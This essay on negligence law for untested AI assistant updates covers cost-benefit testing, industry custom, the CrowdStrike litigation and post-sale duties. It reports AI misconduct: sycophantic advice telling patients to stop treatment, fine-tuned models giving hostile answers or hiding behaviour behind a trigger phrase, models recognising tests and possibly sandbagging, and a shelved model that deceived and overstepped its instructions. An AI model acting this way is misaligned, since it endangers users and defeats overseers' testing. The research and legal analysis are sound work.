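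With 10,000 users, the same update has an expected loss of $1,000 a week. The test would save $600, so no reasonable company would spend $2 million on it.

The answer also depends on how long the update stays in use. If the company would discover the problem within a week anyway, the test is worth its cost only for an assistant with more than about 33 million users. If nobody would notice the problem for a year, that threshold falls to about 640,000 users.

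A company can use the same arithmetic to estimate when it can stop testing. For the large assistant, with an update that will be in use for one week, $20 million of expected loss remains after the $2 million test. Another $2 million test would be worthwhile if it removed $2.5 million of that loss, but not if it removed only $1 million.

These figures assume the company already knows the update is dangerous, but it would be testing to find that out. If only one in 100 similar updates carries the added risk, testing all of them saves an average of $300,000 per update. A $2 million test of each update would then cost too much, but an afternoon of test conversations would still be worth the expense.

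Testing also delays a release, and that delay is sometimes its largest cost. Suppose the assistant is already encouraging patients to stop treatment, causing 10 serious injuries a week, and an engineer has written an instruction that would prevent them all. The full test takes a week. Waiting for it would cost $50 million in injuries, more than the $30 million the test would save even if the fix were as risky as the update in the example. A careful company might try the instruction in a few conversations, release it that day and keep testing afterward. The same reasoning would not justify releasing an update early if it only made the assistant more talkative.

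Jurors also estimate the probability of an injury after it has happened. In an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), about a quarter of the participants who decided in advance thought a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Among those who learned that a flood had occurred, more than half found the city negligent for not paying for the precaution.

A company that does this calculation in writing takes a further risk, because jurors can be appalled by a memo that puts a dollar value on a patient's life, even if the formula describes reasonable care. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages partly because of evidence that Ford had weighed the cost of a safer fuel system against deaths and injuries, and delayed the improvement.

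### Custom and *The T.J. Hooper*

A company accused of testing too little will often reply that it tested as much as its competitors, a defense Hand considered in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). The economics teacher Jim Whitney reproduces the main passages of the opinion under the same title.

In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Radio reports had forecast strong winds, and other tows had taken shelter. The only radio sets on these tugs belonged to the crew, and they did not work. The tugs' owner had not supplied any, and only one line of coastal carriers supplied them to its tugs.

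Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. He concluded that the tugs should have had radios because suitable sets were cheap and fairly reliable.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as one in which going without a radio was common practice. Hand was more cautious, finding no custom either way because some tugs had radios and others did not. In that situation, he reasoned, a court could say that those with radios "were right, and the others too slack."

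Sycophancy testing was in much the same state in April 2025. Anthropic had published the questions from its sycophancy evaluation, while OpenAI's release process included no such test. A court could find that OpenAI tested too little without finding the same of the whole industry. OpenAI's best reply would be that everyone knew weather forecasts were useful, whereas nobody had yet shown that sycophancy test scores predicted injuries.

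### What AI companies do now

Industry custom is still evidence of reasonable care, so jurors would want to know what careful companies do before they change an assistant. One source is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. NIST advises organizations to measure a system's performance under conditions similar to actual use, evaluate it regularly for safety risks, and plan for monitoring, incidents and changes after release.

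Kierans and colleagues argue that such standards already carry legal force, because American courts ask what practice is reasonable. That overstates it a little, since a jury may consider a voluntary standard and then disregard it. The NIST framework is also very general. Choi points out that NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure these risks. A plaintiff could use the framework against a company that had no plan for checking changes, but not to prove that 20 test conversations were too few.

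Developers' own publications are more specific. A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's tests and known risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on health questions, mental health conversations with simulated users, deception and obeying restrictions. It also includes evaluations by two outside bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) includes a test of whether the model is deceptive about obstacles in its work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the next day, sets out separate precautions for research, use by the company's own staff and public release.

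All of this concerns new models. Outsiders can see very little of how companies test the edits and small updates they make between models, and OpenAI's release notes seldom mention tests. A plaintiff could therefore show a strong custom of behavioral testing before a major release, but she would probably need internal documents or former employees to show what companies do before they change a sentence in a system prompt.

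Testing practice has varied even for major models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said outside evaluators had finished testing for scheming and some other dangers before most of its staff began using the model, while another said its outside tests came afterward.

OpenAI has also said that it will work with other developers on voluntary industry standards. These could give juries a definite benchmark for a company's testing. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, however, a court could still find that a company that met the standards had tested too little.

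### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI provided the clearest recent example of a company acting on its behavioral tests when it confirmed on September 28, 2026, that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for further directions.

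This is useful evidence for plaintiffs because it shows that a leading developer can test a model's behavior before release and cancel a launch over the results, even when the model is otherwise very capable. After September 2026, a large developer will find it hard to argue that holding back a model for its behavior is impractical.

The decision is weaker evidence of how much testing small updates require. OpenAI was considering a new flagship model, for which weeks of testing are normal, and the problems were deception and overreach, not bad advice to patients. One company's decision also doesn't establish an industry custom, and the most cautious company in an industry may do more than the law requires. A plaintiff can't use the decision to judge a change from 2025, because the standard of care depends on what was reasonable when the change was made.

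### A company's own rules as evidence

When a plaintiff shows that a defendant broke its own rules, courts usually let jurors consider this but do not treat the rules as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer who slipped on a puddle in a store's garden section relied on the company's manuals about spills. The Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told jurors that the manuals showed what Wal-Mart recognized as ordinary care. A company may set stricter rules for itself than the law requires, and it would have less reason to do so if those rules became legal duties.

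California courts also admit an organization's own safety rules as evidence. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), in which a police car hit another vehicle on the way to an emergency, the state's supreme court reasoned that such rules reflect the organization's informed judgment about which precautions are feasible.

In a case about an untested change, a company's own review procedures would probably be most useful as evidence that review was practical. When someone at xAI got around the company's review of prompt edits in May 2025, xAI could hardly have argued that such review was too burdensome, because it already had a review process. Jurors would still have to decide whether a careful company would have insisted on that review, and whether the review should have included running the assistant with the edited prompt.

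In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that some of its internal practices for the most serious risks exceed current legal requirements. It was referring to statutes and codes such as California's SB 53, so the remark does not show that the practices exceed reasonable care. A jury might decide that some of them are the minimum that reasonable care requires of a company that size.

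Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff cannot prove negligence with safety measures that a company adopted after the accident, though she can use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes it. California has a similar rule. A person harmed by the April 2025 update therefore could not use the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised in May to prove negligence. Someone harmed by a 2026 update could cite that promise, because OpenAI had already made it when the harm occurred.

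### Proposals for a professional standard

Doctors and lawyers usually have more protection than the tugs' owner had, because courts judge them by their profession's customary practice. Where a profession has several schools of thought, a practitioner who follows one held by a respectable minority is not negligent.

Choi suggests that this customary standard may suit AI developers better while their methods are changing quickly. Experts would have to testify about what developers actually do, which would reveal hidden practices. Courts could still condemn obviously unacceptable practices, and Choi proposes compiling a list of the worst ones, as the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to do for cybersecurity.

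Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, would go further and first make AI engineering a profession. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Sharma proposes that engineers should need a license to build commercial AI products, and that they should jointly develop technical standards for particular fields and discipline members who break them. Sharma argues that engineers often either don't know how to build safer systems or work for companies that tell them not to. An engineer who could lose a license would have a reason to refuse to ship an unchecked update, and a manager would find it harder to overrule her.

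The usual objection is that AI engineers have no settled practice for courts to follow. Choi concedes that decades of attempts to define reasonable software development have failed, with little evidence that any approach is safer than another. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology similarly pointed out that a proposed federal framework depended on methods that did not yet exist for evaluating severe risks. Choi is somewhat more hopeful about AI than about software in general, because only a few companies build the most capable models and they use much the same techniques.

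The choice of standard would have mattered in April 2025. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury could have preferred Anthropic's practice of testing for sycophancy. Under the customary standard, OpenAI could have argued that it followed another school of thought, which relied on safety evaluations, experienced testers and trials with users. Accepting that argument seems too generous to a company that had not got around to testing for a fault it knew about. English law also defers to professional opinion but would be less forgiving, because the House of Lords held in *Bolitho v. City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) that a court may reject a professional practice that has no logical basis.

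Licensing engineers also has a more practical difficulty, because the person who adds a sentence about being supportive may be a product manager or a writer, who would not need a license.

### Which side effects a developer should foresee

Research since 2023 has made it much harder for a developer to say that nobody could have foreseen the side effects of fine-tuning.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6 percent. Its answers included a claim that AI should enslave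 humans and a suggestion that a bored user try a large dose of sleeping pills.

The researchers ran controls to find the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the flaws alone were not the cause. They also trained a version to write flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. That model gave harmful answers when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have approved it.

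Later studies found the effect in other settings. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40 percent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were harmful, and even a very small model was affected. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to patterns inside the model that resemble a villainous character. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behavior, so a developer who discovers the problem can often fix it with little extra training.

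These researchers used bad training data on purpose, which a company improving its assistant would not do. Two other studies are closer to ordinary practice. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on popular, harmless sets of instructions and answers, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 5 percent to more than 30 percent. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to be warmer and more empathetic. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks that included medical questions, and the models agreed with users' false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad.

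That last result closely resembles the epilepsy case. A developer that had read the study would know that a friendlier assistant may give worse medical advice. That knowledge is enough to make the failure foreseeable, even though no one could have predicted the exact words the assistant used to congratulate the woman. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, takes seriously the argument that such failures are foreseeable as a class even when no one can predict a particular instance. Yao adds that this helps establish a duty of care but leaves courts with the harder job of dividing fault between the developer and the user.

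*Emergent Misalignment* appeared only two months before the GPT-4o update, so a court might consider it too new to have affected what reasonable care required then. By 2026, when a revised version appeared in *Nature*, a large developer could no longer make that argument. Smaller companies that fine-tune someone else's model might still say they had never heard of the finding, but the standard depends on what a reasonable company doing that work would know.

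### What behavioral tests cost

Sycophancy tests were easy to find by the end of 2025. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) asked three assistants questions about mathematics and medicine, then disputed their answers. The assistants changed their answers in 58 percent of cases, and in about 15 percent of cases they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. OpenAI had built a usable test within about three months of the failed update. In August 2025, it reported that GPT-4o had given sycophantic replies to 14.5 percent of prompts designed to provoke them, and GPT-5 to less than 6 percent.

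Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. Participants in their experiments still rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more, which may help explain why OpenAI's April 2025 update did well in A/B tests.

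Automated audits have made such tests cheap. One model plays the user, and another grades its conversation with the assistant. Anthropic released two free tools for this in late 2025, Petri and Bloom. It used Petri to test 14 models on 111 scenarios. It used Bloom to build tests for four kinds of behavior, including sycophancy toward delusional users, and ran them on 16 models. Designing and generating all the Bloom tests took a few days.

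Auditing one update this way might cost about $1,200. Suppose a company runs 1,000 conversations about health, and each uses 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) across the three models. At $10 per million tokens, that costs $200. Paying a doctor to read the 50 worst conversations might add $1,000. These prices are invented too, but even if the real cost were 10 times higher, it would be trivial for a company with 500 million users.

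Larger tests are feasible for the leading developers. According to its *Safety overview*, OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, before releasing the model. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol, another OpenAI model.

### What behavioral tests miss

A cheap test is of little use if its results don't predict what happens after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, compares prompts written to provoke bad behavior with simulations of ordinary use, checking both against how often each kind of misbehavior occurred once the model was public. In 12 of 13 cases where the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by more than half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. The provocative prompts were right in 7 of the 13, about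 as often as a coin toss.

A company that ran only difficult prompts could argue that it followed normal practice, and a plaintiff could reply that simulating ordinary use was a known and better method. But Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks ahead of GPT-5.6 launch* reports that the simulated and real rates of one kind of cheating by GPT-5.4 differed by a factor of 10 or more. Simulating ordinary use well also requires a large stock of real conversations, which a new or small company won't have.

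Models can also often detect when they are being tested. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 recognized OpenAI's older evaluations as tests with a probability of 99.72 percent. OpenAI's simulations largely avoid this problem, because the model classifies them as tests about as often as it does real use. OpenAI's alignment researchers have also published reasoning in which a model tries to predict which answer will get the best grade. A model that behaves well because it expects to be graded may behave differently with a patient.

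A model might even do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI admitted in the GPT-6 Astra system card that if the model did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it," according to Transformer, an AI newsletter. For most updates, this is unlikely to be a problem. An assistant that has become too agreeable has no reason to hide it, so the twenty messages from imaginary patients would probably reveal the change.

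These limits protect a company that tested sensibly and missed something. They help much less if it ran no test, because a precaution doesn't have to be perfect to be worth taking. The test in the invented example missed 40 percent of the harm and was still worth 15 times its cost. (How many conversations a tester would need to detect a rare answer matters for causation.)

### Staged rollout, monitoring and rollback

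A company can also limit the damage after release, and may argue that this makes testing beforehand less necessary. *Carroll Towing* gives the argument some support, because the precaution the barge's owner omitted, keeping a bargee on board, was a form of monitoring. Hand blamed the bargee's absence for the barge's sinking, though not for its breaking loose, since the men from the tug would have ignored a bargee. Someone on board would have found the leak and called for help, and the tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat.

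In a staged rollout, the company releases the change to a few users first. If the update in the invented example goes to 1 percent of users for a week, the expected loss that week falls from $50 million to $500,000. But that group would average only one injury every 10 weeks, so the company would very likely see no injuries and conclude that the update was safe. A staged rollout is therefore useful mainly if someone also examines the conversations. The users in the first group are also patients, and one who is hurt can still claim that a $200 test would have protected her.

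Monitoring means checking conversations after release, usually with automated filters. It can reveal problems that no tester imagined, because it covers what users actually say. It can also be expensive. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview that it had added monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever outside users run GPT-6 Astra with tools, at significant computing cost. Monitoring is poor at detecting harm that looks like a pleasant conversation, and it usually comes too late to protect the first person affected. Reading users' conversations about their health also intrudes on their privacy.

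A rollback shortens the time in which a bad update can hurt people. Rolling back an edit to a system prompt may take only minutes, which is a good reason to require less testing of such edits than of a newly trained model. But a company can restore the old version only after it notices the problem. If the woman with epilepsy stops her medicine on the first evening, a rollback the next morning doesn't help her unless the company also tells her the advice was wrong.

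Reasonable care will usually mean combining testing before release with safeguards during or after it. For an urgent safety fix, a short test may be enough if the developer monitors the change closely and can reverse it quickly. A planned change to an assistant's personality can wait, so the developer should test it properly for likely dangers, then release it gradually.

### Developers and deployers

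The standard of care is the same for everyone in principle, but it accounts for what each company knows and can do. Choi suggests that courts might expect someone who builds models to have the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning, and someone who cleans data to know much less. By the same reasoning, OpenAI should know the research on fine-tuning, while a parcel company that rents a model should know that chatbots can go wrong after an update and that it ought to test its own before customers use it.

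Changing a model affects uses that its developer has never seen, so the developer should test broadly. A deployer can concentrate on testing its own service. DPD, for example, had no reason to test its chatbot's answers about epilepsy, but it could have tested a few dozen messages written as if by angry customers at very little cost.

A deployer with few users may still need extensive tests if those users are vulnerable. Suppose a clinic offers an assistant to 10,000 patients with epilepsy, and an update adds a weekly risk of one serious injury per 20,000 patients. The expected loss is $2.5 million a week. The $2 million test was far too expensive for an ordinary assistant with that many users, but if it prevented 60 percent of this loss, it would save $1.5 million a week and pay for itself in less than two weeks.

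Responsibility is harder to divide when the developer updates a model that other companies have built into their products. A clinic may have tested its assistant thoroughly in March, on a version that the developer replaces in April. Developers often let business customers keep the old version for a time while they test the new one. A clinic that has this option but lets its assistant switch automatically is taking a risk with its patients. If the developer changes the model without notice, the clinic has no chance to test the change, and only the developer could have checked it before it reached patients.

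## What courts have said about faulty software updates

*Delta Air Lines v. CrowdStrike* is the lawsuit closest to a dispute over an untested change to an AI assistant's behavior. A Georgia judge ruled that, if Delta's account is true, CrowdStrike could have been grossly negligent in releasing an update without testing it on even one computer.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike sends out both new versions of the program and small content updates, which contain rules for detecting those signs.

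CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a type of rule, introduced in February 2024, that had 21 fields when Falcon supplied values for only 20. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the rules that CrowdStrike tested and released that spring accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never tried to read the missing value. On July 19 the company released a rule that required a particular value in that field. Falcon tried to read past the end of its list, which crashed Windows.

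CrowdStrike had run 12 automated test cases and a stress test on the new type of rule, and had released four such rules in March and April without trouble. It put the July rules through an automatic file check, which wrongly assumed that Falcon would supply all 21 values. In an earlier review, CrowdStrike said it had relied on this check, the March tests and the previous successful releases.

According to The Stack, new versions of Falcon went first to CrowdStrike's own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose which computers would receive them, but content updates skipped those steps. CrowdStrike concluded that every new rule should have its own test and a staged rollout.

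CrowdStrike described its content updates as configuration data rather than code. An AI company may draw a similar line between an edit to a system prompt, which is only text, and a new model. But a content update or a prompt edit can change how the whole system behaves. Delta calls the July update untested, while CrowdStrike says its checks didn't cover the fault. An employee who had a colleague proofread a prompt edit, but never asked the assistant a question, would be in much the same position as CrowdStrike.

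CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, according to Delta Air Lines' *Complaint* (2024), more than 8.5 million computers had crashed, and many could not restart. Delta reset about 40,000 servers by hand and canceled about 7,000 flights over five days. Delta puts its loss at more than $500 million, which Gizmodo breaks down as $550 million in costs and lost revenue, less $50 million saved on fuel. American and United were almost back to normal within three days. CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta recovered more slowly because its systems were outdated and it refused help, so even a finding of gross negligence might not make CrowdStrike responsible for the whole loss.

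### The Georgia ruling

Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024, alleging that the company had bypassed Microsoft's certification process for kernel software, released the update to everyone at once, and installed it on Delta's computers although Delta had not enabled automatic updates. Its most effective allegation was that if CrowdStrike had tried the update on one computer, that computer would have crashed.

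On May 16, 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let the gross negligence claim proceed, relying on that allegation. She also cited the admission by CrowdStrike's president, who had accepted a "Most Epic Fail" award at a hacking conference, that the company had done something "horribly wrong." AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* quotes her ruling that this was enough under the "indulgent standards applicable to a motion to dismiss." She had to accept Delta's allegations as true, and she did not find that CrowdStrike had tested carelessly. Georgia's test for dismissal is even more generous to plaintiffs than the federal one.

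OpenAI called its decision to launch the April 2025 update "the wrong call," and a plaintiff could quote those words in the same way she used the president's remark. The rule against using later safety measures to prove negligence would not normally exclude a company's own description of its mistake. Many courts also distinguish between a repair, which the rule covers, and an investigation into what went wrong, which it often does not.

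Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) described Delta as free to pursue much of its case, while Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* presented the ruling as a defeat for the airline. Delta had already withdrawn its claims for product liability and unfair business practices, as CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* explains, but Transportation Today lists them among the claims the judge threw out. Judge Ellerbe dismissed part of the fraud claim and let a claim for computer trespass continue. Because Delta withdrew the product liability claim, the case will not settle whether a faulty update is a defective product.

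In its report for the quarter ending April 30, 2026, CrowdStrike wrote that discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, was still under way. No later ruling on the gross negligence claim is known as of early December 2026.

### Why ordinary negligence is not enough for Delta

Delta had a contract with CrowdStrike and lost only money. Under the economic loss rule, a company in that position usually has to sue for breach of contract, not negligence. Otherwise it could accept a limit on damages in exchange for a lower price, then avoid the limit by calling the breach a tort.

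Courts make an exception when the defendant has broken an independent duty, one that the law would impose even without the contract. In the New York case *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), for example, a fire alarm company received a signal from a Manhattan skyscraper, but its dispatcher ignored it, and the fire spread. The state's highest court held that the company owed a duty of care apart from its contract, partly because fire alarms protect the public. It also held that a contract could not excuse gross negligence, and left a jury to decide whether the dispatcher had been grossly negligent.

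Delta's general arguments against the economic loss rule did not persuade Ellerbe. She wrote that both companies were sophisticated and could have agreed to avoid it. The trespass claim fits the exception for independent duties most clearly, because a Georgia statute forbids computer trespass regardless of the parties' contract. A duty to test carefully is harder to separate from the service Delta was paying for, so CrowdStrike may raise the rule again at summary judgment.

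The contract also limits what Delta can recover. According to Autismit Wiki's *Delta Air Lines v. Crowdstrike*, it caps each side's liability at twice the fees for the subscription term and excludes lost revenue, but neither limit applies to gross negligence or willful misconduct. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to be in the single-digit millions. Transportation Today took the ruling to suggest the same, but under these terms that would be true only if Delta failed to prove gross negligence or willful misconduct. A finding that CrowdStrike's testing was grossly negligent, rather than merely negligent, could therefore increase the damages by close to $500 million. CrowdStrike has also asked a federal court to declare that the limits apply and that it was not grossly negligent, according to the law firm FMG Law.

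In an earlier case, *Baidu v. Register.com* (2010), a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a gross negligence claim despite a contractual limit on liability, because a domain registrar had allegedly ignored its own security procedure. An intruder posing as the Chinese search company Baidu had asked one of the registrar's employees to change the account's email address. The employee requested a security code, received the wrong one and made the change anyway, which let the intruder divert Baidu's visitors to another site. A business customer harmed by a change like xAI's in May 2025, when someone bypassed the review of prompt edits, could make a similar argument.

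These obstacles would matter less to the woman with epilepsy than they do to Delta. The economic loss rule doesn't apply to bodily injury, so she can sue for ordinary negligence even though she has a contract with the company. The company could still invoke its terms of service against her.

### What an assistant's terms of service can exclude

OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. For a subscriber paying $20 a month, the cap is $240, which would be a small fraction of the woman's hospital bill alone.

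Courts do not always enforce a cap on liability. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court held that a hospital could not make patients give up negligence claims as a condition of treatment. The court considered, among other things, whether the service was a practical necessity and whether customers had any power to bargain. Users cannot negotiate with OpenAI either, but an assistant is less necessary than a hospital, and California courts often enforce the releases that people sign at gyms and ski resorts. A user who sues might have to argue that people now depend on assistants for medical information, or that a cap hidden in long terms is unconscionable.

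Her case would be stronger if she could prove more than ordinary carelessness. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), which concerned a disabled girl who drowned at a summer camp, the same court refused to let a release excuse gross negligence. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), it held that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury. Under the Restatement (Third), a seller's disclaimers do not bar a product liability claim for personal injury from a new product. A company's terms could therefore protect it better against a negligence claim than against a claim that its assistant was defective.

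English consumers have firmer protection because, under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business cannot exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence.

Business customers have the least protection, especially in the United States, where courts generally enforce the liability limits that companies agree to in contracts. If a developer updates a model without warning and a clinic's AI assistant starts giving patients bad advice, the clinic may owe those patients millions but recover only a year or two of fees from the developer. The clinic could negotiate a higher limit or an indemnity (a promise to cover its losses), but a small clinic may not get either.

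English courts can refuse to enforce unreasonable limits on damages in a business's standard contract terms. In *St Albans v. International Computers* (1996), an error in a supplier's software overstated a town's population, so the council set a local tax too low. The contract limited damages to £100,000, a fraction of the council's loss. The trial judge found the limit unreasonable, noting that the supplier was far larger than the council and had insurance of £50 million. The Court of Appeal agreed, though it reduced the damages. Lord Justice Nourse also rejected the supplier's argument that the council had accepted such faults by buying a system still in development. A court could reject the same argument from an AI company that releases features as experiments or previews.

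If the woman had her seizure while driving and hit a cyclist, the company could not use its terms against the cyclist, who never agreed to them. It might try to recover what it paid the cyclist from a deployer that had promised to indemnify it. If a user dies, the family's position is less certain, because in some states a release signed by the user can also defeat relatives' claims.

Many software contracts also require arbitration, so a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge or jury. An arbitrator could find an untested change negligent, but the decision would bind only the parties and might never become public.

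### The passengers' lawsuit

Delta passengers who lost money because of CrowdStrike's update sued the company for negligence, alleging that it had failed to develop, test and deploy the update properly. They wanted compensation for hotels, new flights, taxis and vacation days. In *Order* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2025), Judge Robert Pitman dismissed the case without considering whether the testing had been careless.

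Pitman based his ruling on the Airline Deregulation Act, which bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. The passengers argued that the Act didn't apply because CrowdStrike was a security company with customers in many industries. Pitman replied that their own complaint described its software as essential to the airlines' operations. He reasoned that if suppliers had to pay for disrupted flights, they would charge airlines more or change their services. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) affirmed the ruling without giving reasons.

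The decision could affect assistants that airlines use. An American in Jake Moffatt's position, misled about a fare by an airline's chatbot, might be unable to sue the airline or the developer for negligence, although he could still sue for breach of contract. Pitman noted that the act does not displace claims for physical injuries from operating an aircraft. Most other industries have no such law. Even without it, the passengers would have had to overcome the usual limits on recovering purely financial loss.

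Investors also lost their fraud suit, which Pitman dismissed in January 2026 because they had not adequately alleged severe recklessness or a motive to mislead them, as Bloomberg Law's *CrowdStrike Beats Investor Suit Over Massive Software Outage* (2026) reported. Those issues are also different from whether CrowdStrike tested carefully.

### Rulings on other updates

The fullest official discussion of careless deployment comes from a regulator and concerns the stockbroker Knight Capital. On August 1, 2012, Knight sent millions of mistaken orders to American exchanges and lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had installed new trading code on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the update reactivated a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier.

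In an October 2013 order, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the deployment. Knight had also moved part of the old function's code in 2005 without retesting it. Before trading opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

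The failure resembles Grok's in July 2025, when a code update restored abandoned instructions. The SEC's reasoning could help a plaintiff show that careful deployment includes having a second reviewer, retesting old code and assigning someone to read the alerts. But the SEC was enforcing a rule that requires brokers to have adequate controls, and no similar rule covers most changes to assistants, so a jury in a negligence case would have to decide for itself whether those precautions were necessary.

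Rulings on phone updates have mostly concerned whether owners consented to them. In 2007 an Apple update disabled some iPhones that their owners had unlocked for use with other networks. In 2010 a federal judge in California granted Apple summary judgment on claims of trespass and computer intrusion because the owners had installed the update voluntarily. In 2018 another judge there allowed similar claims to go forward over updates that slowed iPhones with old batteries, since the owners said Apple had not told them about the slowdown. Apple later settled for at least $310 million.

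These theories are of little use in cases about ChatGPT or Grok, because a company that changes an assistant alters software on its own servers and so does not interfere with the user's property. But the phone cases do show that users who accept an update do not thereby accept its hidden effects. For example, a user who welcomed an announcement that an assistant would be warmer did not agree to worse medical advice.

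In 2016, a small claims court ordered Microsoft to pay $10,000 to Teri Goldstein, a California travel agent who blamed an unrequested upgrade to Windows 10 for making her work computer unusable. Microsoft dropped its appeal. However, small claims decisions set no precedent, and this one gave no reasoning about testing that other courts could adopt.

### Duties after a sale

A company may also be negligent in how it responds once it discovers that a product is dangerous. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts on products liability, published in 1998, describes a duty to warn customers after a sale. A seller should give a warning if a reasonable person in its position would, which depends on four conditions:

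- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people who need a warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
- It can reach them effectively, and they can act on what it tells them.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A company that made ladders in 1998 might have sold them through hundreds of shops and have no idea who owned them. A company that runs an AI assistant has its users' accounts and can message them. If its staff discover on Monday that a weekend prompt edit has led the assistant to encourage patients to stop treatment, they can restore the old prompt, search for affected conversations, and tell those users to speak to a doctor. All four conditions seem to be met in that case.

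Section 11 is more lenient about recalls. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and then carries it out carelessly. The drafters worried about the cost of finding and replacing products that people had been using for years, and thought regulators were better placed to decide when that was worthwhile. California's standard jury instructions go further, allowing jurors to find a manufacturer negligent for not recalling or modifying a product if a reasonable manufacturer would have done so.

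The cost argument is weak for assistants because a company can often restore an old version remotely. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argued in *Proximity-Driven Liability* (2014) that companies should expect wider duties as they learn more about their products' users and gain more control over the products after sale. The European Union's product liability rules already take control over updates into account, but American courts have not generally gone that far.

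Section 11 could even be relevant to OpenAI's rollback in April 2025, if a court treated ChatGPT as a product and the rollback as a voluntary recall. If the restored version was still too sycophantic, a user it harmed in May could argue that OpenAI had not carried out the recall with reasonable care. OpenAI would reply that it had chosen the best version available at short notice.

In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences* (2009), a heart monitor malfunctioned during surgery and a heated catheter burned the patient's heart, so he needed a transplant. The manufacturer had known about the software fault for years and had written a fix, but had not recalled the older monitors. A Washington appeals court upheld the verdict against it, including more than $8 million in punitive damages. An AI developer that knew about a dangerous behavior and had a tested correction ready would have even less excuse,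 because it could issue the correction without recalling any devices.

These rules matter mainly after the company learns of the danger. When it ships the untested change, the ordinary duty of care applies, because the company is supplying new behavior to users at that point rather than dealing with a product it has already sold.

### How a crash differs from a bad answer

Delta alleges that a test on a single computer would have exposed the fault. This allegation is strong because the same file crashed one machine after another, and nobody argues that a crash is acceptable behavior. If Delta is right, almost any test would have been enough, so skipping testing could look like gross negligence.

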